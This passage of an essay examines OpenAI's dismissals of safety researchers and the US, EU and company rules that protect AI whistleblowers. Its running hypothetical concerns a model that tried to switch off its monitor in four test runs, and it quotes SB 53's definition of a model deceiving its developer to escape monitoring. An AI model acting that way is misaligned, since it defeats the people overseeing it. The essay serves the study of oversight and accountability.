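A company that is honestly enforcing a rule should be able to show that it wrote the rule before the conduct took place. Google could do this for its two-week notice period. OpenAI says it had clear policies on sensitive information, and it very probably did, as nearly every technology company does. But Korbak's case depends on whether OpenAI had also written down what he could tell METR before he told them. The letter suggests that it had not, at least not fully. A rule against reading an executive's email without permission hardly needs writing down, so Wang's defence depends on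 her statement that she had permission and opened the message by accident.

Equal treatment is a better test than the existence of a rule, because most organisations have rules that nobody follows. An investigator could list everyone at OpenAI who sent material to METR or Redwood Research that summer, and see what happened to those who were equally careless but had never criticised the company. If OpenAI warned them but dismissed Korbak, he has a strong case. OpenAI has a strong case if it dismissed them too, or if nobody else was as careless. The public has no such list. Gebru's colleagues could make the comparison in her case because they had all submitted papers to the same reviewers.

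*Fortune* and other outlets have described a series of departures by safety staff at OpenAI. Early in 2026 the company also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to a summary by KFGO. These cases alone do not show whether OpenAI treats critics worse than other staff, because large companies regularly dismiss people and reporters mostly hear about the ones who object. A comparison would also have to count the critics OpenAI has kept.

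The company should give the employee its reasons in writing at the time, so that it is difficult to find a better explanation later. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni says he heard the reasons on an exit call and has invited OpenAI to write to him with any specific concerns. On 1 October, OpenAI spoke publicly of mishandled information. It has since added a "pattern of misconduct" and repeated violations. That doesn't contradict the first version, and a company may say more once its former employees have attacked it in public. A dated letter to each of them would show whether the later explanation matches the reasons OpenAI had at the time.

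### What the timing can show

All three had written about safety on X in the weeks before they lost their jobs. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that the company allowed him to say so. Wang, whom the letter credits with coining the term "pacing", responded to Coxon's resignation by warning about the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself.

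How suspicious this looks depends on how many of their colleagues were doing the same. Suppose 80% of OpenAI's safety staff posted such things in September, and the company dismissed three of them for reasons that had nothing to do with the posts. The chance that all three had posted would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If only 20% had posted, the chance would be 0.8%, and the dismissals would look much more suspicious. Nobody has published the real share. After Coxon resigned, so many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote bluntly about the danger that people began to ask why their companies let them, which suggests the share was fairly high.

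The dates also fit OpenAI's version. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, and The Information published its article on Astra on 1 September. A company that started a leak inquiry then might well finish it by the end of the month, regardless of what its staff had posted on X. The timing is stronger evidence in Gebru's case, because her employment ended almost as soon as she had set her conditions and emailed her colleagues. In Aschenbrenner's case, the six months between the document and the dismissal suggest that OpenAI did not consider the leak urgent, unless it had only just found out.

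An independent investigator could resolve much of this without revealing any secrets. OpenAI says its investigation was thorough but does not say in its statements who carried it out. An outsider bound to confidentiality could read Korbak's messages to METR, compare them with the policies in force on each date, and publish only a conclusion. METR has its own copies of those messages, though it declined to comment to NPR. Wang's account would be even easier to check, because if she asked the IT department to remove her access, that request and her message to the executive should both be dated.

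Previous inquiries are not very encouraging. Google reviewed Gebru's departure and changed some of its procedures in early 2021, but did not publish its findings. The old OpenAI board's dispute with Altman also ended without a full public report. An inquiry with unpublished findings may help a company's leaders do better next time, but it does not help the people whose reputations are at stake.

On these tests, OpenAI's handling of the dismissals looks poor if the three have described it accurately. Concluding that the company dismissed them for their views would take much more evidence. Managers give vague reasons for many honest dismissals, often because lawyers have told them to say little. Balesni calls his own dismissal "pretextual", and he may be right, but like the public, he cannot see the company's evidence. OpenAI could also have been justified in one case and not in another.

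### The effect on people who stayed

A chilling effect occurs when employees stay silent because they fear being treated as an earlier objector was. Wang described one when she wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three have an interest in saying this, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff since they left. But the claim is plausible, because colleagues who do not know what the offence was cannot tell what to avoid. If an employee knew that Korbak had sent METR a forbidden file, she could avoid sending such files and still talk to METR. But if she knows only that he talked to METR and lost his job, her safest course is to avoid talking to METR at all.

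This would happen even if the dismissals were entirely justified. OpenAI could therefore reduce the damage without admitting fault, by telling staff which kinds of conduct it had punished. The research leader did part of this in a memo assuring staff that raising concerns was still safe. But a description of what the company does punish would be more useful, particularly to people whose job is to raise concerns with outsiders.

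In the *Fortune* article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) used the dismissals to argue against letting AI companies regulate themselves. Executives of OpenAI and other companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump in the same week. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and so is hardly neutral, but the argument does not depend on who was right about Korbak. Outsiders will often learn that a company has broken a voluntary pledge only if an insider tells them, and an insider's willingness to do so depends partly on what happened to the last person who spoke up.

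### New rules on outside contact

The bodies the three wrote to do not appear to have answered publicly, and none of the three seems to have sued, which leaves open whether the law would protect what they did. OpenAI did say that it agreed with their recommendations to bring in outside auditors as promised, keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. The three had also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with those experts.

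OpenAI gave part of an answer in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, along with rules on employee discussions, disputes and publication. The three had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within that run. This is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI dismissed Korbak to get rid of METR, although the company may have felt unable to drop METR after the publicity.

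The access is narrower than what Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

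Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed it because the partners are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. That seems fair, since six evaluators with access to unreleased models and training records can learn a good deal that no outsider could have learned a year earlier.

The rules for talking to employees matter most to anyone in Korbak's old position. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask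 Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

If Ruth's company adopted the same rules and approved her as a contact, she could tell the evaluators about the four runs in which the model tried to switch off its monitor. They could then look up the logs and publish the finding without the company's confirmation. But if she told them that the chief executive had dismissed the logs in a private meeting, they would probably be unable to verify it, and the company could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

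These rules would have given Korbak a much clearer idea of what he was allowed to do. They would also deter an unapproved employee who is worried about the leadership, because the evaluators would have to tell the company about the approach before hearing the details. The rules apply to only four organisations, and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's records alongside METR in the summer, is not one of them. Unless OpenAI has privately given its staff further rules, a researcher who takes a call from Redwood still has to guess what to say.

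## What does the law protect?

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract rules out that reason. A researcher who misjudges what she may tell an outsider can therefore usually be fired legally. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not companies, so an employee who raises a concern needs a law that covers her job, the concern and the person she tells.

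The three researchers OpenAI dismissed probably fail on the last point. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that the law protects California whistleblowers when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", but the word's ordinary meaning is wider than its legal one.

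### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers, according to a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) protects a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

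Ruth tests models for this behaviour, so SB 53 covers her. It doesn't cover her colleague in billing, and it probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out,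 without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a model's bad medical advice killed a few hundred people in separate incidents, the deaths would not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not help a researcher who thinks a legal military use of a model will kill civilians.

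Covered employees can also report violations of the Act's transparency rules, which make some of a company's promises legally binding. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Leaders can therefore still abandon a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But if an employee sees the company break a promise still in the framework, they can report it as a violation of the law.

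The report must go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Act doesn't name directors, though they probably count as people with authority over a researcher. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This rule does not entitle officers or directors to see reports that accuse them. The timetable is slow for someone in Ruth's position. If directors receive a report every 13 weeks and she complains at a random time, there is about a 23% chance that they will hear of it before a release three weeks away.

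If the company punishes Ruth, she must first show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had reported nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the similar comparison in the case of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. These rules of proof would help them only if they had been dismissed for telling someone on the Act's list.

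Before trial, a court can order a company to stop retaliating, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend the order. Ruth can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins, but SB 53 sets no amount of compensation, so she would also have to seek lost pay under other laws.

### Does the computing threshold leave gaps?

SB 53 applies only to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

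Anthropic's safety staff don't lose their protection for that reason. Training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one. The whistleblower chapter then covers dangers from any of the company's "foundation models", a term that sets no minimum amount of computing. If Ruth's model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations but her employer had once trained another with 2 × 10^26, she could still report the smaller model as a danger.

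The transparency rules leave a gap because they mostly cover models above the threshold. Ruth's employer would not have to publish a safety report on the smaller model, and a false statement about it might not violate the Act. She could then claim protection for reporting that the model was dangerous, but perhaps not for reporting that the company had lied about it.

SB 53 doesn't apply at all to a company that has never crossed the Act's training threshold of 10^26 operations, however capable its models are. This will matter more as training becomes more efficient. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and another 4 × 10^25 in fine-tuning is over the threshold. But the Act doesn't mention the computing that a company uses for experiments or to generate training data, and this computing can be considerable.

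Employees may not know whether the Act covers them. A lawyer advising a worried employee at a smaller company would have little to go on besides public estimates of the computing behind its models, and Kaplan wrote that such estimates have typically been too high for Claude models.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust its scope, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final Act, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027 but cannot make them. Legislators had a reason to base the test on the number of computing operations, since a company can plan its computing before training but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. A test based on what the model can do would match the danger more closely.

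### The general laws of California and New York

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers nearly all employees in the state, including those in jobs such as billing. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a law or regulation has been broken and who report it to a government agency, someone with authority over them or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also protects those who testify in a public body's inquiry and those who refuse to take part in a violation. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, courts presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

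The billing colleague can use this law to report that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, but not to report a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 also has a trade secret exception that the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 does not repeat. That could make SB 53 the better choice for a researcher whose evidence reveals how a model works.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes transparency rules much like California's on frontier developers but has no whistleblower chapter. New York had less need for one because its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, already protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. Section 740 also covers former employees and independent contractors, and the danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths.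 A worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and New York is the exception. An engineer in Manhattan who warned the authorities about a model that might kill 40 people would therefore have better protection than an engineer in San Francisco who gave the same warning.

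### Securities law and going public

A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, forbids anyone from obstructing a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

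Insiders raised a similar concern about OpenAI in July 2024. They said its non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators, according to Transformer. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If Ruth's information led to a $50 million penalty, she could receive between $5 million and $15 million, more than the $3.4 million of unvested shares she would lose by leaving in month seven. But she must report a violation of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety, and a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

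Employees gain legal protection for reporting fraud when their company goes public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Act does not protect an employee of a private company who reports the same fraud to her manager, and she can claim double back pay under federal law only if she has also reported to the SEC. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and its staff should gain the Sarbanes-Oxley protection once its registration takes effect.

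When a company goes public, its leaders also make more statements that could turn out to be false. If a company told investors that it delays models that fail its safety tests, and Ruth knew that it had released one anyway, she could report the statement as a possible fraud. But a prospectus can also weaken her case, because a company that warns investors that its models might cause a catastrophe has not misled them on that point by later releasing a risky one.

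### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. The national laws that implement the directive cover employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. If an employer treats someone worse after they make a report, it has to prove that it did so for other reasons.

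The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. So a release that is legal in California may still violate the AI Act, and an employee in Paris could report it as a breach.

Unlike SB 53, the directive also sometimes protects people who go to the press. An employee is protected if the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". But it is far from clear that a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco could rely on a European country's employment law, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

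The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers reports by Google DeepMind's London staff that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if they don't involve a breach of the law. Transformer suggests that many of the directive's protections still apply in the UK, although the country left the EU before it had to implement them.

### The proposed federal law

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers in private companies. The closest is a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to a committee that day, and it had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost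 always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still treated these measures as proposed law. They also describe a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that includes whistleblower protections.

Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It has no threshold for computing power, deaths or damage. It would also cover reports of weak security that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, the problem Aschenbrenner described in his memo. Reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or people inside the company with authority to act.

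Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay with interest. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months without work would receive $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest, compensation and legal costs.

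The bill would not protect a disclosure to a newspaper or to METR. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblowers, support the bill but argue that it leaves three significant gaps. Executives have reason to worry that wording as broad as "failure to appropriately respond" could cover almost any release decision that a researcher disagrees with. The bill would give them some protection by requiring the researcher's belief to be reasonable and by limiting who can receive a protected report, since a mistaken report to a regulator does much less damage than one to a rival.

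### Collective protest and disloyalty

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 may protect staff who sign a letter together, because it lets employees act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. However, in 1947 Congress excluded supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other employees on the company's behalf, whatever their job title. Hubinger and Marks lead teams at Anthropic, so they are probably supervisors. Courts also exclude managers who help to make company policy. The Act is therefore least likely to protect the senior people whose criticism has the most influence.

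The protest must also concern the signers' interests as employees. A letter asking for a ban on retaliation clearly does, but a court could find that a letter asking the company to stop training models has too little to do with working conditions, because it is mainly about what the company makes. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* might have had a better argument, since they wrote about automating work that many of them do for a living.

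Even a protest about working conditions can lose its protection if it is disloyal. In 1949, during a contract dispute at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, some of the technicians handed out leaflets that called the station's programmes second-rate but did not mention the dispute. The company dismissed ten people. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals and wrote that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge" than disloyalty to an employer. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that "disloyalty" was so vague that judges could use it to condemn many legitimate tactics.

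Courts still disagree about how far the decision reaches. In 2017 a federal appeals court allowed the dismissal of workers at a chain of sandwich shops over posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. The posters did mention a labour dispute, as they were part of a campaign for paid sick leave. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the 1935 Act, had wanted to protect such attacks unless they were maliciously false, but the court rejected that test, over a dissent. A year earlier another appeals court had sided with the board and protected satellite-television installers who told a news programme that they were under pressure to mislead customers.

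An employee who says "Our model may kill people" is attacking the company's product about as severely as an employee could. But an AI company might struggle to call that statement disloyal if its own chief executive has said much the same. Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, which made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the warning itself was a betrayal.

### Non-disparagement and arbitration clauses

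Agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 are harder to enforce in California than they look, but the state does not ban every promise to stay silent. Since 2022, separation agreements there have had to let people discuss workplace conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. SB 53 also prohibits using a contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports. A former researcher who signed a non-disparagement agreement could therefore say that the company had filed a false safety report. She might still break the agreement by calling the company's leaders reckless if what they did was lawful.

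The National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that employers may not even offer ordinary employees severance pay in return for broad promises of silence. The ruling doesn't protect supervisors, and the board often reverses itself when a new president changes its members.

Federal trade secrets law offers narrower protection. Since 2016, it has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A researcher who wants to report a danger that breaks no law may want to ask a lawyer whether she can describe it without revealing the secret.

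Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to private arbitration. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that employers can enforce such clauses and can make each worker bring a case alone. Workers with Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt and can insist on going to court. SB 53 has no such exemption, and federal arbitration law would probably override one if it did. Arbitration suits a company that wants to keep model details confidential, but it also keeps retaliation out of public view, so other employees can't learn from the result. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her book about the company, according to Transformer. Grassley's bill would let AI whistleblowers avoid arbitration even if they had agreed to it in advance.

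### Four disclosures

Suppose Ruth's company has revenue above $500 million and her model used more than 10^26 operations. The table shows the likely result of each of four disclosures if she worked in California, New York or an EU country.

| Disclosure | SB 53 | California's general law | New York's general law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false safety report, told to a public authority | Protected | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
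| A reckless release that breaks no US law, told to a public authority | Probably protected | Not protected | Probably protected | Protected if it seems to break EU law |
| A public post attacking the chief executive | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Rarely protected |
| Confidential test results, sent to an outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

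**The false report.** The company's safety report falsely denies the four runs in which the model tried to switch off its monitor. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Ruth can report a violation to the Attorney General. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the statement is false, not proof. The company could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but she would keep her protection even if that defence succeeded.

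The company probably did not have to report the four runs as a critical safety incident, because the Act excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Ruth's complaint should therefore be about the false statement. If the model had used less than 10^26 operations, she would do better to report the danger, or to argue that the company had lied about following its published framework.

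The law protects Ruth here better than it deters the company. The fine for such a violation is at most $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

In the **reckless release** case, the company reports the four runs accurately, follows its framework and releases the model anyway. Nobody has broken a US law, so Section 1102.5 does not protect Ruth. Under SB 53 she can report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a model escaping control and killing 10,000 people meets the definition. But it is unclear whether her estimate of 3% is high enough. The Act covers a "foreseeable and material" risk without giving a minimum probability, and the courts have had little time to set one in its first year.

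Courts have interpreted very similar words in the law that protects federal employees by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how severe it would be. Ruth's case is strong on severity and timing but weak on likelihood. A company lawyer would call the harm speculative because there is a 97% chance that nothing happens. Ruth's lawyer would reply that no regulator would accept a 3% chance of 10,000 deaths from a new aircraft. The second argument seems better, especially because Ruth only needs reasonable cause for her belief. But if other experts who saw the logs thought her figure was far too high, she could lose on reasonable cause too.

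Ruth posts on X that the chief executive is gambling with people's lives. No US whistleblower law protects her, because none covers reports made to the public. Labour law probably doesn't either, since she wrote alone and about the product. She would have a much better case if she and three colleagues, none of them supervisors, posted that the company punishes people who report safety problems and asked for a rule against it.

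California also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. If Ruth's post urged people to support a bill on AI safety, her lawyer could argue that firing her violated that law. The company would answer that it fired her for attacking its chief executive, not for her politics. Courts have read "political activities" broadly, but it is unclear how they would treat a post that both supports a bill and attacks the chief executive.

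For now, researchers who criticise their leaders on X depend mostly on those leaders' tolerance. OpenAI tolerated Korbak's critical posts, for example, but the law probably did not require it to.

**The outside evaluator.** Ruth sends the logs to an evaluator whom the company has not authorised to see them. Bullock's reading fits the wording of SB 53 and Section 1102.5, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor someone inside the company. European law can protect someone who publishes information when the danger is imminent, but a private message to an evaluator is not publication, and an evaluator is not an authority unless it is working for one.

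Ruth's best argument under California law is that Section 1102.5 also forbids employers to punish an employee because they think she might go to the government. If an email showed that her company dismissed her because it feared the evaluator would lead her to the Attorney General, she might win. Without such evidence the argument is weak, because the company can say it dismissed her for an ordinary breach of confidentiality.

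Bullock has reason to doubt that the law should change. Anyone can set up an organisation and call it an evaluator, and a company can't check the computer security of every recipient its staff might choose. Legislators could address this concern by protecting disclosures only when they go to evaluators that a public body has approved. California's 2026 bill on approving organisations to assess AI risks could provide a list of such evaluators.

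Until then, Ruth should send the logs to the Attorney General instead. SB 53 would probably protect her for disclosing the same facts there for the same reason. Sending the logs to both would be much riskier, because the company could dismiss her for what she told the evaluator and might well prove that it would have done so even if she had not gone to the Attorney General.

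## Who inside an AI company hears a complaint about its leaders?

Ruth can also take her concern to people inside her company. SB 53 protects her if she does, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel. How much this helps depends on who reads her report and whether that person works for the executive she is complaining about. OpenAI has published its full reporting policy and Anthropic has published part of its own, so outsiders can see part of the path a complaint would take inside each company.

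### A complaint at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, including intentionally breaching the policies on AI safety. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. Ruth needs only a reasonable belief, so the policy still protects her if she turns out to be wrong. The policy also covers contractors, but it covers former employees only in the EU.

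Suppose Ruth works at OpenAI and discovers that a manager removed four failed runs from a safety report. She can report this misconduct to her own manager, the Compliance team, HR, the legal department or the security investigators. She can also use the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 for anonymous reports (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI aims to acknowledge Ruth's report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to investigators, who collect documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a rule. They discuss their findings with HR, then agree on the outcome and any punishment with "the appropriate manager". In a serious case, OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee. Ruth should get an update within 30 days, and later hear as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. If she had complained about retaliation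 or harassment, the company might contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to check that nobody was punishing her for reporting it.

Now suppose the manager reported the runs accurately and the chief executive is releasing the model anyway. Ruth has an AI safety concern, and OpenAI prefers that she raise it in ordinary discussions. If that fails, she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance consults people who understand the subject and can then conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

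OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for finishing the review. Compliance will tell Ruth when it ends, which could be after the model goes on sale.

The policy is still much better than the version it replaced. Transformer had criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against the person complaining. Compliance now coordinates the reports. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, and finds that it at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, and little evidence of how independent Compliance is from the executives.

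### When the complaint is about the chief executive

OpenAI has not published a separate procedure for complaints about its chief executive. The check for conflicts of interest would stop an investigator from investigating a close friend, but every investigator at the company ultimately works for the chief executive. Only the board could act as "the appropriate manager" in such a case. A conscientious compliance officer would presumably go to the Audit Committee at once, but the policy leaves this to the company's judgement.

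Ruth could write to a director herself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records OpenAI's answer that staff can report to a board member or board committee. Neither the policy in force at the time nor its replacement lists directors among the people to approach. The lists are only examples, so Ruth would not be breaking the policy, but to be confident of that she would have to know about OpenAI's answer to an outside survey. OpenAI could fix this by adding one independent director's address to the list.

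Anthropic's published policy covers a narrower set of complaints. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. Employees and directors can use it, and apparently so can research partners and outside evaluators. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider of reporting systems.

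Under the version AIWI examined, reports go to the responsible scaling officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. A report about the officer's conduct goes to the president, Daniela Amodei. If Ruth worked at Anthropic and accused Dario Amodei of breaking the policy, her report would normally go to Kaplan, who co-founded the company with him and works under him. The president is Dario Amodei's sister and chairs the board. Either might handle the complaint with integrity, but Ruth can't know that when she decides whether to report.

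Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally is a good first step for a researcher who has seen something odd but doesn't know whether it violates a long and frequently revised document.

### Breaking a rule and making a bad decision

Most reporting systems exist to find people who have broken rules. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI (2024) sent complaints about strategy, research plans and launches to the teams responsible for them. A researcher who thought a launch was reckless would have been referred to the people planning it.

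Under the 2026 policy, Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the chief executive has never seen Ruth's logs, her report could bring them to his attention, and perhaps to that of the Safety and Security Committee. If he has read them and still puts the risk at 0.3%, Compliance can close the case without deciding whose estimate is better. OpenAI prepares staff for this by telling them that if a decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

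Executives have good reason to limit the review in this way. A compliance officer probably knows less than Ruth or the chief executive about whether a model is hiding its behaviour. If the officer could block a release, the company would be giving its hardest decisions to someone who knows less and isn't responsible for the results.

To tell whether a decision was well reasoned, Compliance must judge some of the reasoning. It will need experts for this, and the people who know the model best may be the ones who approved it. AIWI says it is unclear whether the experts would come from inside or outside OpenAI.

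At Anthropic, what staff can report as a breach depends on what the company has promised, so once it dropped its commitment to pause, staff could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Ruth could raise her logs there, but no one would have to make a decision about them.

### How the other companies compare

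For its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, asked companies about their reporting systems. The table combines their answers with AIWI's account of what the companies had published by January 2026.

| | Published policy | What staff can report, by the company's account | Anonymous reporting | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to lower standards | Yes, with technical protection | None at the time of the survey; since 2026, 30 days for an update on misconduct |
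| Anthropic | For breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The same, plus misleading statements about AI | Yes, with technical protection | No answer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but not its detailed policies | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update, 90 for an outcome |
| xAI | No | Breaches of law | Yes, but with no technical protection specified | None |
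| Meta | No | No answers | No answers | No answers |

Google DeepMind has the best answers in several columns. It also told the Future of Life Institute that staff can take a complaint to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. But outsiders can't check this against the detailed policies, and nobody has published figures on how often the company meets the deadlines. The institute also notes a November 2025 lawsuit in which a former Google Cloud director claimed that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported misconduct. The allegation concerns a different part of Google, so it is weak evidence about DeepMind.

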